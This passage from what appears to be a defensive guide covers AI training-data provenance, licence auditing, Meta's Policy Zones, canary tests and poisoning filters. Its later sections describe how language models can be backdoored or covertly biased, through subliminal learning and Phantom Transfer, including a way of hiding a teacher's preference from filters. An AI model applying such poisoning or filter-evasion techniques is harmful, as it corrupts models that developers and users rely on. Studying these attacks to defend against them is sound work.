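Gan and Ghodsi report speedups of up to 269 times for models and 180 times for datasets. The model figure comes from GPT2-XL with the SHA-3 hash function. With SHA-256, which many ordinary processors have special instructions to accelerate, the speedup for models was between 1.1 and 30 times. The share of data-loading time spent on authentication is more useful to a developer. In small batches, it fell from 41% to 13% for a set of 50,000 images and from 76% to 5% for about 40,000 texts. The extra digests added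 6.5% and 5% to the datasets' storage. Going from one supplier to 128 increased authentication time by only 15%.

Sentry can compare the running total with the signature only after the last record has gone through, when the model has already trained on the data. For a small fine-tuning set, a failed check wastes one pass. But a large language model may train on most of its pretraining data only once, so the warning would come at the end of the run. Signing the data in smaller portions would reduce the wasted training.

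Sentry and Atlas also protect against different people. Sentry assumes that the supplier signs honestly and the user's checking software is secure, and it checks for changes anywhere in between. It keeps no record of how the supplier made the dataset, so it would not reveal that the supplier had left out a filter. Gan and Ghodsi see the two as complementary, with Sentry speeding up the checks inside a system like Atlas. They also note that Nvidia's newer Hopper and Blackwell chips support protected computing, which may eventually close the gap that Atlas leaves on graphics processors.

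### Inventories of datasets and models

A developer who learns that a dataset is poisoned needs to know quickly which products used that dataset. Software companies have a similar problem with faulty code libraries, and they handle it with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. Two common SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions that cover models and datasets.

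In May 2026, a cybersecurity working group of the G7 (2026) published minimum elements for an AI inventory. Italy and Germany led the work. According to *AIBOM Fields Explained*, a guide by the software company Redwerk, each dataset's entry has ten fields, including its hash, provenance, licence, sensitivity and dependencies on other datasets. The dependencies field would have covered the RedPajama papers that reached Olmo 3 through Proof-Pile-2. According to SecurityWeek, the agencies stressed that the elements "are not mandatory".

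The hash is the most useful of these fields to a sceptical buyer because the buyer can check it against the file, whereas the provenance field may be only the supplier's account. *TAIBOM* (2025) tries to address this weakness by adding integrity statements and attestations to the inventory and passing them between organisations' systems. An inventory built this way would contain much the same evidence as Atlas, but an ordinary one takes far less work to produce and may already be enough for the urgent task of identifying which models to examine.

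### Government guidance

The fullest official advice on the subject is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), published in May 2025 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Four of its ten general practices concern provenance and integrity:

- Use reliable sources, and track data in a signed, append-only ledger so that no single party can change it undetected.
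- Use hashes to check data in storage and in transit.
- Sign the original data, have each person who revises it sign the revision, and use signature methods that can resist a quantum computer.
- Process data on trusted infrastructure, including secure enclaves.

The other six cover access controls, encryption, certified storage, privacy techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessments.

The agencies also say that an organisation should examine a dataset before taking it in and sign it on arrival. Any lasting change to a record, such as cropping an image, should be documented and saved as a new entry. The organisation should check the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. The agencies accept that an append-only database may conflict with a need to delete old material.

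For lists of links, they recommend the hash check from the brake caliper example, and that whoever compiled the list regularly visit the links to see what has changed. They concede that crawled web pages have no original version to hash, and suggest relying on consensus instead. A developer might, for example, trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data properly not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists.

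Consensus would stop someone who bought a single expired domain, but it is much weaker against mass commenting or an operation with many sites, such as the Pravda network.

The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Given later experiments by Souly and colleagues, a developer shouldn't rely on this against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

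The main later guidance is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which the centre expanded in March 2026 with seven foreign agencies, including the NSA. The update adds advice to quarantine outside data on isolated systems and test it before it enters internal ones. The full text, which New Zealand's NCSC-NZ also publishes, recommends keeping inventories of AI systems and a registry of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. It also warns that hashes and signatures only verify that data matches what its source published, so they do not cover changes made before publication. In July 2026, CISA and its partners published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers software inventories in general.

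### Genuine records of poisoned data

A signature proves who approved a dataset and that nobody has changed it since, but it is not evidence that the contents are harmless. The supplier in the BenchDoor experiments could have signed every poisoned dataset with a valid key. Similarly, a web crawler can make an authentic copy of a page that includes a planted comment.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes a rule for software engineering that prevents this confusion. Each kind of evidence has a fixed list of properties it can establish, and an organisation rejects any claim that goes beyond the list. An attestation can count as evidence of how a product was built, and an inventory as evidence of what it contains, but neither counts as evidence that the product is safe. A blue team could apply the same rule to data and require a separate check of the contents, however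 good the signatures are.

| Attack | Would integrity checks catch it? | How the record could help afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the image behind a listed link | Yes | Shows which listed images changed |
| Editing a stored dataset after its owner signed it | Yes, unless the attacker has the key | Identifies the last good version |
| Adding bad records during an approved step | No | Points to the step and whoever signed for it |
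| Entering false rankings as an annotator | No | Lists everything else that person ranked |
| Selling a poisoned dataset | No | Lists every model that used the dataset |
| Posting comments on many websites | No | Helps little unless the extractor marks comments |

Provenance records are arguably most useful after something has gone wrong. In the experiment by Rando and Tramèr, putting a backdoor in the finished model took about 2,100 false rankings out of 42,500. If 20 annotators had split the 42,500 rankings equally, each would have entered about 2,100, roughly the number needed for the backdoor. A blue team that found one suspicious ranking and knew who had entered it could check that person's twentieth of the dataset first, whereas without names it would have to check the whole dataset.

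Using provenance to find the rest of an attacker's data depends on someone finding the first bad record, and on the provenance showing which text the attacker contributed. Provenance for crawled text usually identifies the source only by web address. An attacker who posts 6,300 comments on unrelated sites leaves 6,300 poisoned pages with nothing obvious in common, each attributed to an innocent owner. Provenance would be much more useful if the text extractor labelled comments as a separate source.

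Provenance also allows a developer to sort sources into tiers and focus its effort on the doubtful ones. For example, it might fine-tune only on data from suppliers it has vetted and screen anonymous web text more strictly. RAND's *Data Provenance* describes a similar approach for retrieval systems, where trust filters let the model see only vetted documents. It lists citation counts and institutional affiliation among the signals for scoring sources. These signals measure reputation, and an attacker can exploit a reputable source, for example with a well-timed Wikipedia edit. Developers should therefore still check data from high-tier sources, though less than data from other sources.

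The third benefit is that a developer can return to the last checkpoint saved before the first bad record, if the log shows when each record entered training. How much work this saves depends on where the poison was. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a pretraining run, the first should appear about 0.4% of the way through, so the developer would have to repeat almost the whole run. If the poison was in a fine-tuning dataset, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages.

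## Enforcing rules on how data may be used

A provenance record can show that a chat log came from a repair shop's customers, but it does not stop anyone from training a model on the log in violation of the developer's usage policy. To prevent that, the developer has to turn the policy into a test that a program can run before training starts.

### From a written rule to a check

Suppose a bicycle repair shop lets an AI developer use its customer chats for research until June 30, 2027. When the chats enter the pipeline, the developer gives each one a label that stays with every copy. The label has five fields: the licence, the customer's consent, the permitted purposes, a trust level that reflects how well the developer has vetted the source, and an expiry date. Before a training job starts, a program compares the labels with the job's purpose and date, and blocks the job if any field fails.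 A blank field should also fail, because otherwise anyone could get around a rule by deleting the label.

Now suppose the developer merges the 20,000 chats with 80,000 posts from a cycling forum that allows commercial use. The merged dataset has to obey both sets of rules:

| Field | Forum posts | Repair-shop chats | Merged dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Credit the forum | Do not republish | Credit the forum and do not republish |
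| Consent to training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose | Research or commercial | Research | Research |
| Trust level | Low | High | Low |
| Expiry | None | June 30, 2027 | June 30, 2027 |

The combined dataset carries the obligations of both original datasets and can be used only for purposes that both allow. It also takes the earlier expiry date and the lower trust level. A job to train a commercial chatbot therefore fails the check. If each record has kept its own label, the developer can drop the chats and train on the 80,000 posts. If the whole dataset has a single label, the developer can't use any of the 100,000 records for this job.

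*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) followed a similar rule, applying the strictest condition when a dataset had several licences. But some merges have no valid label. A share-alike licence requires anyone who adapts the data to release the result under the same licence, so a merged dataset can't satisfy two different share-alike licences. Longpre and colleagues found that people who repackage datasets frequently replace such licences with looser or stricter ones. When a merge has no valid label, a program should stop and refer it to a lawyer.

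### Missing and wrong licences

If a label is wrong when the data enters, every later check will enforce the wrong rule. Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who audit AI datasets, traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets back to their creators to find the original licences. They then compared these with the labels on three websites where developers look for data.

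| Website | No licence given | Label too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

The auditors could find no licence for about 30% of the datasets, so more than half of the licence fields left blank on each site could have been filled in. They think contributors caused many of the wrong labels by mistaking the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data.

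The last column also counts restricted datasets that have no label at all. For a developer who already avoids unlabelled data, it is more useful to know how often a label that permits commercial use is wrong. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, 462 of the audited datasets had such a label. According to the audit's figures, 122 of them (26%) were licensed only for non-commercial or academic use, and another 164 had no licence that the auditors could find. Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, the auditors counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence, though the terms may not bind people who got the output from someone else.

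The Initiative later extended the audit to nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which also checked the terms of the websites and models that the data came from. Only 21% of the text, measured in tokens, had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% had at least one source with a non-commercial restriction. Often that source was a model whose provider forbids competing uses.

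A developer who applied the strictest-rule merge to whole datasets would therefore have almost no text left for a commercial model. The 99.8% figure overstates how much text is off limits, because one restricted source is enough for a whole collection to count as restricted, and it is unsettled whether all these terms are enforceable. This is a good reason to label individual records. In the 2024 audit, Longpre and colleagues found that most large collections don't give developers enough information to separate the unrestricted parts from the rest.

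Two audits from Queen's University in Canada followed licences from datasets to models and then to applications. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay with the material. It found that 96.5% of datasets labelled with these licences lacked the full licence text. Among models trained on datasets that had all the required documents, only 27.59% kept the datasets' copyright notices.

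*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. Where all three links had one, permissive licences survived to the end in 95.1% of cases, but each category of licence with stricter obligations survived in less than 7%. Share-alike terms, for example, survived in 739 of 15,678 chains.

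One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has a permissive licence and appears in 1,656 applications. Of its 21 listed training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms. A check that rejected datasets with no declared licence would have stopped the model's developers from using those nine.

These audits track labels, and a lost label does not always mean that someone broke the law, because US courts decide case by case whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. The chains also include only models that declare their training data, about 7% of the models on Hugging Face. The most widely used tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had trained on an unlicensed dataset, so the problem may be easier to reduce than its size suggests, and a blue team could start by investigating those datasets.

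A wrong licence label can let pirated data pass an automatic check and expose a developer to legal claims. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under the permissive MIT licence, so such a check would have approved it. In a case against Anthropic, which later settled for $1.5 billion, a US court held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not.

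### Summaries and generated data

A correct label can be lost when a program transforms the data. A system that looks for copies of the original will find exact matches but may miss data derived from it. Meta (2025) gives an example from the software that traces data through its own systems. If a Facebook Dating user enters "Buddhist" and the same word later appears inside a longer record, the software reports a match with high confidence, but it finds no match if a program converts a list of two religions into the number 2. Meta keeps a wider list of possible flows, including ones like this, for people to review.

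A language model's summary of the repair-shop chats would pose the same problem. It could reveal that a certain customer had crashed without repeating a single sentence from the chats. Invented questions and answers based on the chats could reveal it too. Someone who saw only the new text couldn't tell which rules applied to it.

The safer approach is to ignore the wording and label everything a job writes according to everything it read. If the job used a language model, its output should also inherit any conditions in that model's terms. This covers summaries and generated text, but it also restricts a lot of harmless data. A count of the chats the shop received last year would inherit a research-only label, and so would any table that included the count. Engineers call this label creep. To limit it, they need a way to remove labels from output that is no longer sensitive, but anyone who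 can do that can also remove a label that should stay, by mistake or on purpose.

### Policy Zones at Meta

Meta (2025) describes one of the largest systems of this kind, Policy Zones, which covers the data warehouse behind its AI training. The system's basic principle is that restrictions on derived data must be at least as strict as those on the source.

Data about users' messages, such as delivery times, gets the label MESSAGING_DATA when it enters the system. When an engineer submits a query, a parser works out which tables the query would read and write. A policy service then checks that the label permits the engineer's purpose and that the output table has the same label. If so, it issues a signed token, and the service that controls access to the tables checks for this token before releasing data.

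Similarly, an AI training job takes on the labels of the data it reads and passes them to everything it writes, including intermediate datasets and the finished model. These labels stay with the model, so they can still be checked if a later job retrains it. Each model also has a declared type that states its business purpose, such as a spam filter for messages.

Meta's Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. Automatic enforcement is therefore feasible at a very large company, but Meta doesn't give a detection rate or a false positive rate, so the system's accuracy is unclear. Before Meta could trace anything, it had to catalogue its data, which took several years.

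Meta's account of the difficulties is also useful to a red team. The parser reads SQL, the standard language for database queries, but some jobs use general programming languages. Meta has built special connections for these jobs, and where those connections are incomplete, it stores restricted data separately. Data also moves between the warehouse and other systems with their own version of Policy Zones, and Meta says that the requirements are "eventually mirrored" from one to the other. A red team could test whether data can be used in prohibited ways before the requirements are mirrored.

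The process for removing labels is also worth examining. Meta's first policy language could express complicated exceptions, but engineers struggled to work out why the system had blocked them. Meta replaced it with simple labels and moved the exceptions into a separate approval process, where a human expert or another privacy system can decide that a label no longer applies. The rules are now easier to follow, but enforcement depends more on those approvals being correct.

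According to InfoQ (2026), Meta's controls can respond to a forbidden data flow by logging it, blocking it or sending the data by an approved route. Logging alone does not keep the data out of a model.

### Proving that fine-tuning followed a policy

A customer or regulator can't inspect a company's data warehouse and has to trust the company's account of how it uses the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg et al., 2025) proposes a way to check a fine-tuning run without seeing the data. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

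The developer first publishes a Merkle root of the dataset, in which each record's hash covers its text, source, licence and policy tags. The developer also publishes the hash of a manifest listing the acceptable licences, the training settings and a quota for each category of data. Any change to the data or the rules after that can be detected.

At each training step, the developer proves that every example in the batch came from the published dataset and met the policy, and that the change to the model followed the declared settings. The quotas apply to each epoch, or full pass through the data:

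Σₜ M eₜ ≤ γ

Here eₜ marks the examples used at step t, M sorts them into categories, and γ lists the quotas. In one test, the policy limited medical examples to 5% of an epoch. Finally, a program combines the proofs from all the steps into a single proof that connects the starting model to the finished one.

To keep the cost down, Akgül and colleagues froze the original model and trained only small added matrices called adapters. Their measurements were:

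| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to prove one step, smaller adapter (rank 8) | 16.8 seconds |
| Time to prove one step, larger adapter (rank 16) | 31.2 seconds |
| Time to check the final proof | Under 0.2 seconds |
| Size of the final proof | 4.1 or 5.7 MB, depending on the proof system |
| Increase in perplexity | 2.2% to 3.0% |

The main dataset had 200,000 examples, and the model trained on 64 at a time, so one epoch took 3,125 steps. Proving these steps one after another with the smaller adapter would take nearly 15 hours. Doubling the maximum length of the examples, from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, increased the time per step to 40 seconds. Akgül and colleagues do not name the model they fine-tuned, which makes it hard to predict how long proving would take for any other model.

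No run broke its quotas, but this is weak evidence because the software that chose the examples was designed to respect them. In a more convincing test, the researchers secretly changed the training settings during a run, and the proof failed at once. The method does not check whether labels are true, so the proof would still have been valid if a developer had included Books3 with its MIT label. It also covers only fine-tuning, so a customer learns nothing about the data used to train the original model.

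### Testing enforcement with canaries

A red team can test any of these systems by trying to get forbidden data through it. The safest way is to plant canaries, which are unique, harmless records whose later appearance reveals where data went. For the repair shop, a canary might be an invented chat that contains a random code and is labeled research-only.

The team sends canaries by several routes. One job might copy them, another might merge them with permitted data, and a third might summarise them. The team might also pass some through a script that the parser can't read and give others an expired consent date. It then prepares the data for a commercial model and searches the result. Any canary it finds there is a failure, and the canary's code identifies the route it took.

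The team also needs canaries that the policy allows, because an ordinary quality filter may remove a forbidden canary before it reaches the policy check. Suppose the team plants 100 of each kind, identical in style, and 40 permitted and 4 forbidden ones reach the training set. Since the filters removed 60 permitted canaries, they probably removed about 60 forbidden ones too. The policy check therefore stopped about 36 of the remaining 40, a detection rate of about 90%. Without the permitted canaries, the team might have credited the check with all 96 removals and overestimated its detection rate at 96%.

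If the team can't see the training set, it can look for traces in the model. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), by Nicholas Carlini and others, introduced a measure for this called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

The candidates are all the codes that the canary could have contained. The team ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each, with the most likely at 1. A code made of 20 random bits has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates. If the real code ranks first, its exposure is 20 − 0 = 20 bits, the maximum. If it ranks 1,024th, its exposure is 20 − 10 = 10 bits.

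Because the code is chosen at random, it is equally likely to have any rank if the model was never trained on the canary. The chance of an exposure of at least b bits is then 2⁻ᵇ, which is 1 in 1,024 for 10 bits and about 1 in a million for 20. A team that tests 1,000 canaries should expect about one to reach 10 bits by luck, so it should set its threshold higher. The team has no such baseline for an ordinary customer chat, because nobody knows what probability a model would have given the chat without training on it.

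The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so exposures from codes of different lengths aren't comparable. Ranking a million candidates is slow, but *The Secret Sharer* includes a faster approximation. The paper also describes using its method to limit how much Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, could reveal about the millions of users' messages it was trained on.

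The model may never write out the code, even when its exposure is high and it ranks first. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of memorisation in fine-tuning, therefore measures exposure and output separately. The ranking can also detect slight memorisation when the output shows none, so a red team that only asked the model to complete the canary could miss a violation.

Finding no canary in the model is weak evidence that the check worked. The model may have trained on the canary once without memorising it, or later training may have weakened the trace. A rewriting step may also have deleted the canary's code but kept the customer's story. Finding no canary in the training set is stronger evidence, but only about that dataset and the routes the team tried. The number of canaries also limits how rare a leak the test can rule out, and real data might lose its label in a way that nobody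 thought to imitate.

Watermarks can help with rewritten text because they spread a faint signal through a document or dataset instead of relying on a single code. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 after full paraphrasing, meaning that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one more than 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to help decide where to investigate, but not for a verdict on any one document. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) found that its watermark remained detectable after a model had trained further on other data, and *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) offers a guaranteed limit on the false positive rate. Both studied fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to a few documents in a pretraining run.

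### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for how developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, manage their training data. Article 10 covers how they collected and prepared the data, where it came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. A developer who labels data at entry will already have much of this information. Article 15 adds that, where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date these requirements would start to apply to most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to as late as December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, so developers should check which date applies.

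Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. This duty began in August 2025 for new models, and models released before then have until August 2027. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce the duty from August 2026. The Commission's template asks for the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, so an outsider could learn that a developer had crawled a cycling forum but not whether a particular post was in the data.

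California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including who owns or supplied them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law in December 2025. Like the European summary, this disclosure describes the data a developer used but does not show whether the developer's checks work.

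European copyright law also lets website owners set a rule themselves. Under the 2019 Copyright Directive, companies may copy publicly available works for data mining unless the owner has opted out, for example in a machine-readable form. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs. The most common form is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a site's owner wants crawlers to avoid.

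The opt-out file applies to a website, not to copies of its text elsewhere. If someone copies the page on brake adjustment to another site, a crawler that visits the copy will find no opt-out. C2PA, the standard for recording where media came from, addresses this by storing the choice in the media file itself. Balan and colleagues explain that its records can include a flag for whether the creator consents to AI training, although the flag helps only if nobody removes it and the crawler checks for it. Permission can also change over time, and a site that allowed crawling last year may forbid it now. A developer that saves the opt-out status and the date with each page can at least show which rule applied when it made the copy, and can find the affected pages if it decides to honour later refusals.

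## Screening datasets for poisoned records

A dataset can have a valid signature and correct usage labels and still contain poisoned records, so a blue team also has to examine the records. It can search for words that are suspiciously common, records that a model processes in an unusual way, or text that a reviewer finds odd. It can also rewrite every record, which may remove poison that the searches missed.

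### Comparing word frequencies

The simplest filter compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset that the blue team trusts. If an attacker has added an invented trigger word to thousands of records, that word will be far more common in the suspect dataset. Draganov and colleagues, who tested a range of filters, scored each word w like this:

ratio(w) = f(w, suspect) / (f(w, reference) + 1/N)

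Here f is the word's share of all the words in a dataset, and N is the number of words in the reference dataset. The 1/N prevents division by zero when the reference lacks the word. If an invented word makes up 0.02% of the suspect text and never appears in a reference of a million words, its ratio is 200.

The filter removes every record that contains a word scoring above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the team runs the filter on a clean dataset and picks the lowest value that flags at most 5% of the records. The filter will probably miss a trigger made of everyday words, and it may remove a harmless record about an unusual subject.

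### Looking for outliers inside a model

As a neural network processes a record, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called activations or the record's representation. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a model gives clean and poisoned records the same label for different reasons, and that the difference should show in these numbers. In one test, they added an invented signature to positive film reviews and labelled them negative, so the model learned to rate any review with that signature as negative. Their method has five steps:

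1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Save each record's activations from the last hidden layer, and group them by label.
3. Compress each group's activations to a few dimensions.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every record to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The fifth step is necessary because k-means finds two clusters even in clean data. Clean records tend to split into clusters of similar size, while poisoned records form a small cluster. The team can also retrain the model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify those records. If they are poisoned reviews, the new model will mostly rate them as positive. Chen and colleagues found that k-means put poisoned and clean records in different clusters more than 99% of the time.

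Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start in the same way, by training a model and grouping the representations by label. They then subtract the group's average from each representation and find the direction v in which the group varies most. Each record x gets an outlier score:

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

R(x) is the record's representation and R̄ is the group's average. If the team expects at most 5% of a group to be poisoned, it removes the 7.5% of records with the highest scores, then retrains the model from scratch.

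The researchers tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 per label. They usually added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label, and the filter often removed all of them. In the worst of their main results, 57 of 250 remained. Even so, the share of triggered images that the model misclassified fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images.

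Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method works. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average representations of clean and poisoned records, σ² limits how much each group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share, it is enough that

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The method's guarantee requires a much larger distance between the averages of the poisoned and clean records when poison is rare. The distance must be about 11σ when 5% of the records are poisoned, and about 1,550σ when 250 records among 100 million are. The method can still work at smaller distances, but without the guarantee.

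Some attackers make poisoned records that are hard to tell from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images with no visible trigger. For each pair of image classes, the researchers gave the filter the class to search, and it flagged 135 suspects from 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. In most pairs, it caught none of the poisoned images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned representations can also be hard to separate when the trigger is a single pixel. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested six defences, including spectral signatures, on poisoned training data for malware detectors. None reliably stopped the attack, because the poisoned files were valid programs that closely resembled normal ones.

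Both methods also require training a model on the suspect data before cleaning it. This is practical for a small classifier, but a developer would have to do a large pretraining run twice. A blue team could use a small model's representations instead, but the small model might not have learned the backdoor that makes the poisoned records stand out. The methods also rely on grouping records by label, which web text lacks.

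### Language-model review and paraphrasing

A language model can screen text that word counts and statistics would misjudge. In the version that Draganov and colleagues used, the model first reads up to 1,000 randomly chosen records and lists any suspicious themes, then checks every record against that list. This method suits datasets that contain a lot of poison. If only 250 of 100 million records are poisoned, a first sample of 1,000 has about a 0.25% chance of including any of them.

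Defenders can have a second model paraphrase every record, which doesn't require identifying the poisoned ones. In Graf and colleagues' tests on web comments, paraphrasing removed most triggers but kept most false claims.

### What a filter removes and what it leaves

Suppose 250 of 100 million records are poisoned, and a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It removes 225 poisoned records and about a million clean ones. The share of flagged records that are really poisoned is

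dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate and p is the poisoned share of the dataset. Here it comes to about one in 4,400. Someone who spent a minute on each flagged record would need around eight years of full-time work to check them all.

The team would therefore have to delete the flagged records unread. Losing 1% of a dataset may be acceptable, but the deleted records could be disproportionately of one kind of text. For example, the word-frequency filter that Draganov and colleagues tested picked out the formatting of code blocks, so it could remove many useful programming examples.

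If a filter catches 90% of 250 poisoned records, the 25 left are fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who knows about the filter can plant 2,500 records and expect 250 to survive. Having to plant ten times as many records would stop some attackers, but not one who can automate the process.

Requiring two filters to agree would make human review more realistic. If each had the rates above and they made independent mistakes, they would both flag about 200 poisoned records and 10,000 clean ones. This would miss about 50 poisoned records, compared with 25 for one filter. Filters that look for similar features tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

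Published false positive rates are often above 1%. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares filters for datasets of images and captions. Against one attack, its own filter caught 99.6% of the poison and removed 4% of the clean data, while a common filter called CLIPScore caught 1.1% and removed 5.1%. Against another attack, TraceGuard's filter removed 16% of the clean data. According to the paper, the few poisoned records a filter misses can be enough to keep an attack working.

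These rates also apply only if the attacker has not adapted to the filter. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends keeping filtering algorithms secret so that attackers cannot practise against them. It also recommends protecting the algorithms from insiders who might swap in a less accurate version. A hash of the filter's code in each attestation would expose such a swap without revealing how the filter works.

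### Subliminal learning

These filters all work only if poisoned records differ recognisably from clean ones. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le et al., 2026) shows that a model can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning.

"Subliminal Learning" describes a main experiment in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a correctly formatted sequence, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Preferences also passed to students trained on computer code written by the teacher.

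Harmful traits can spread in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then had the teacher generate numbers and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers, some calling for crime and violence, about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the comparison models.

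The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and learning the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small step Δ. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two steps is

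Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the trait, and it moves towards the trait unless the overlap is exactly zero. This is guaranteed for any data the teacher generates, but only if the two models start with the same parameters.

The theorem covers only one small training step, so it does not show how strong the effect is after ordinary training. In the experiments, preferences for some animals did not transfer to open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect in open models to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only adapters. If that is right, a developer who trains every parameter may face less risk.

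Subliminal learning also complicates paraphrasing as a defence. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased ordinary text, and strict filters kept only faithful paraphrases. A student model trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins about 19 percentage points more often. The increase was nearly as large when the text contradicted the preference. A blue team that rewrites a whole dataset with one model could therefore add one bias while trying to remove another.

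### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a starting model, which limits what an attacker can do with it. Phantom Transfer (Draganov et al., February 2026) works between different models. The teacher receives a hidden instruction to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and a visible one to answer as briefly as possible. It then answers everyday prompts from Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions.

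The researchers next remove answers that reveal the target. They drop every answer that matches one of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "sterling". GPT-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, then checks each remaining answer three times, and they discard it if any check finds even slight favour towards the target. The remaining answers, such as temperature conversions and one-line definitions, look like training data for a model that gives short answers.

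The experiments used two teachers, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. Each student answered 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite president", and the measure of success was how often it named the target. The 32 poisoned models named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% for models trained on clean answers from the same teachers.

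The results varied a lot between combinations, so an attacker can't count on the method working for a particular target. When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, 96% of the student's answers showed the teacher's preference for Catholicism. But with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the rate for Stalin never rose above 2%. The researchers suspect that the model refused to role-play as an admirer of Stalin. In another test, with 30 public figures, the rate rose by less than 10 percentage points for 19 of them, even in the largest student model.

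The same technique can plant a backdoor. The researchers had one model rewrite the prompts under an instruction to love Reagan and write the answers under an instruction to love Catholicism. They mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. Student models trained on this mix favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger for Reagan, worked much less well.

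### The 11 defences

One of the paper's 11 defences is a baseline that removes a random 10% of the records. In several others, the defender had information that no real blue team would have. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini still named the target after each defence, averaged over the four targets, with Gemma-3 as the teacher.

| Defence | Special knowledge of the attack | Success rate afterwards |
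|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | None | 60% |
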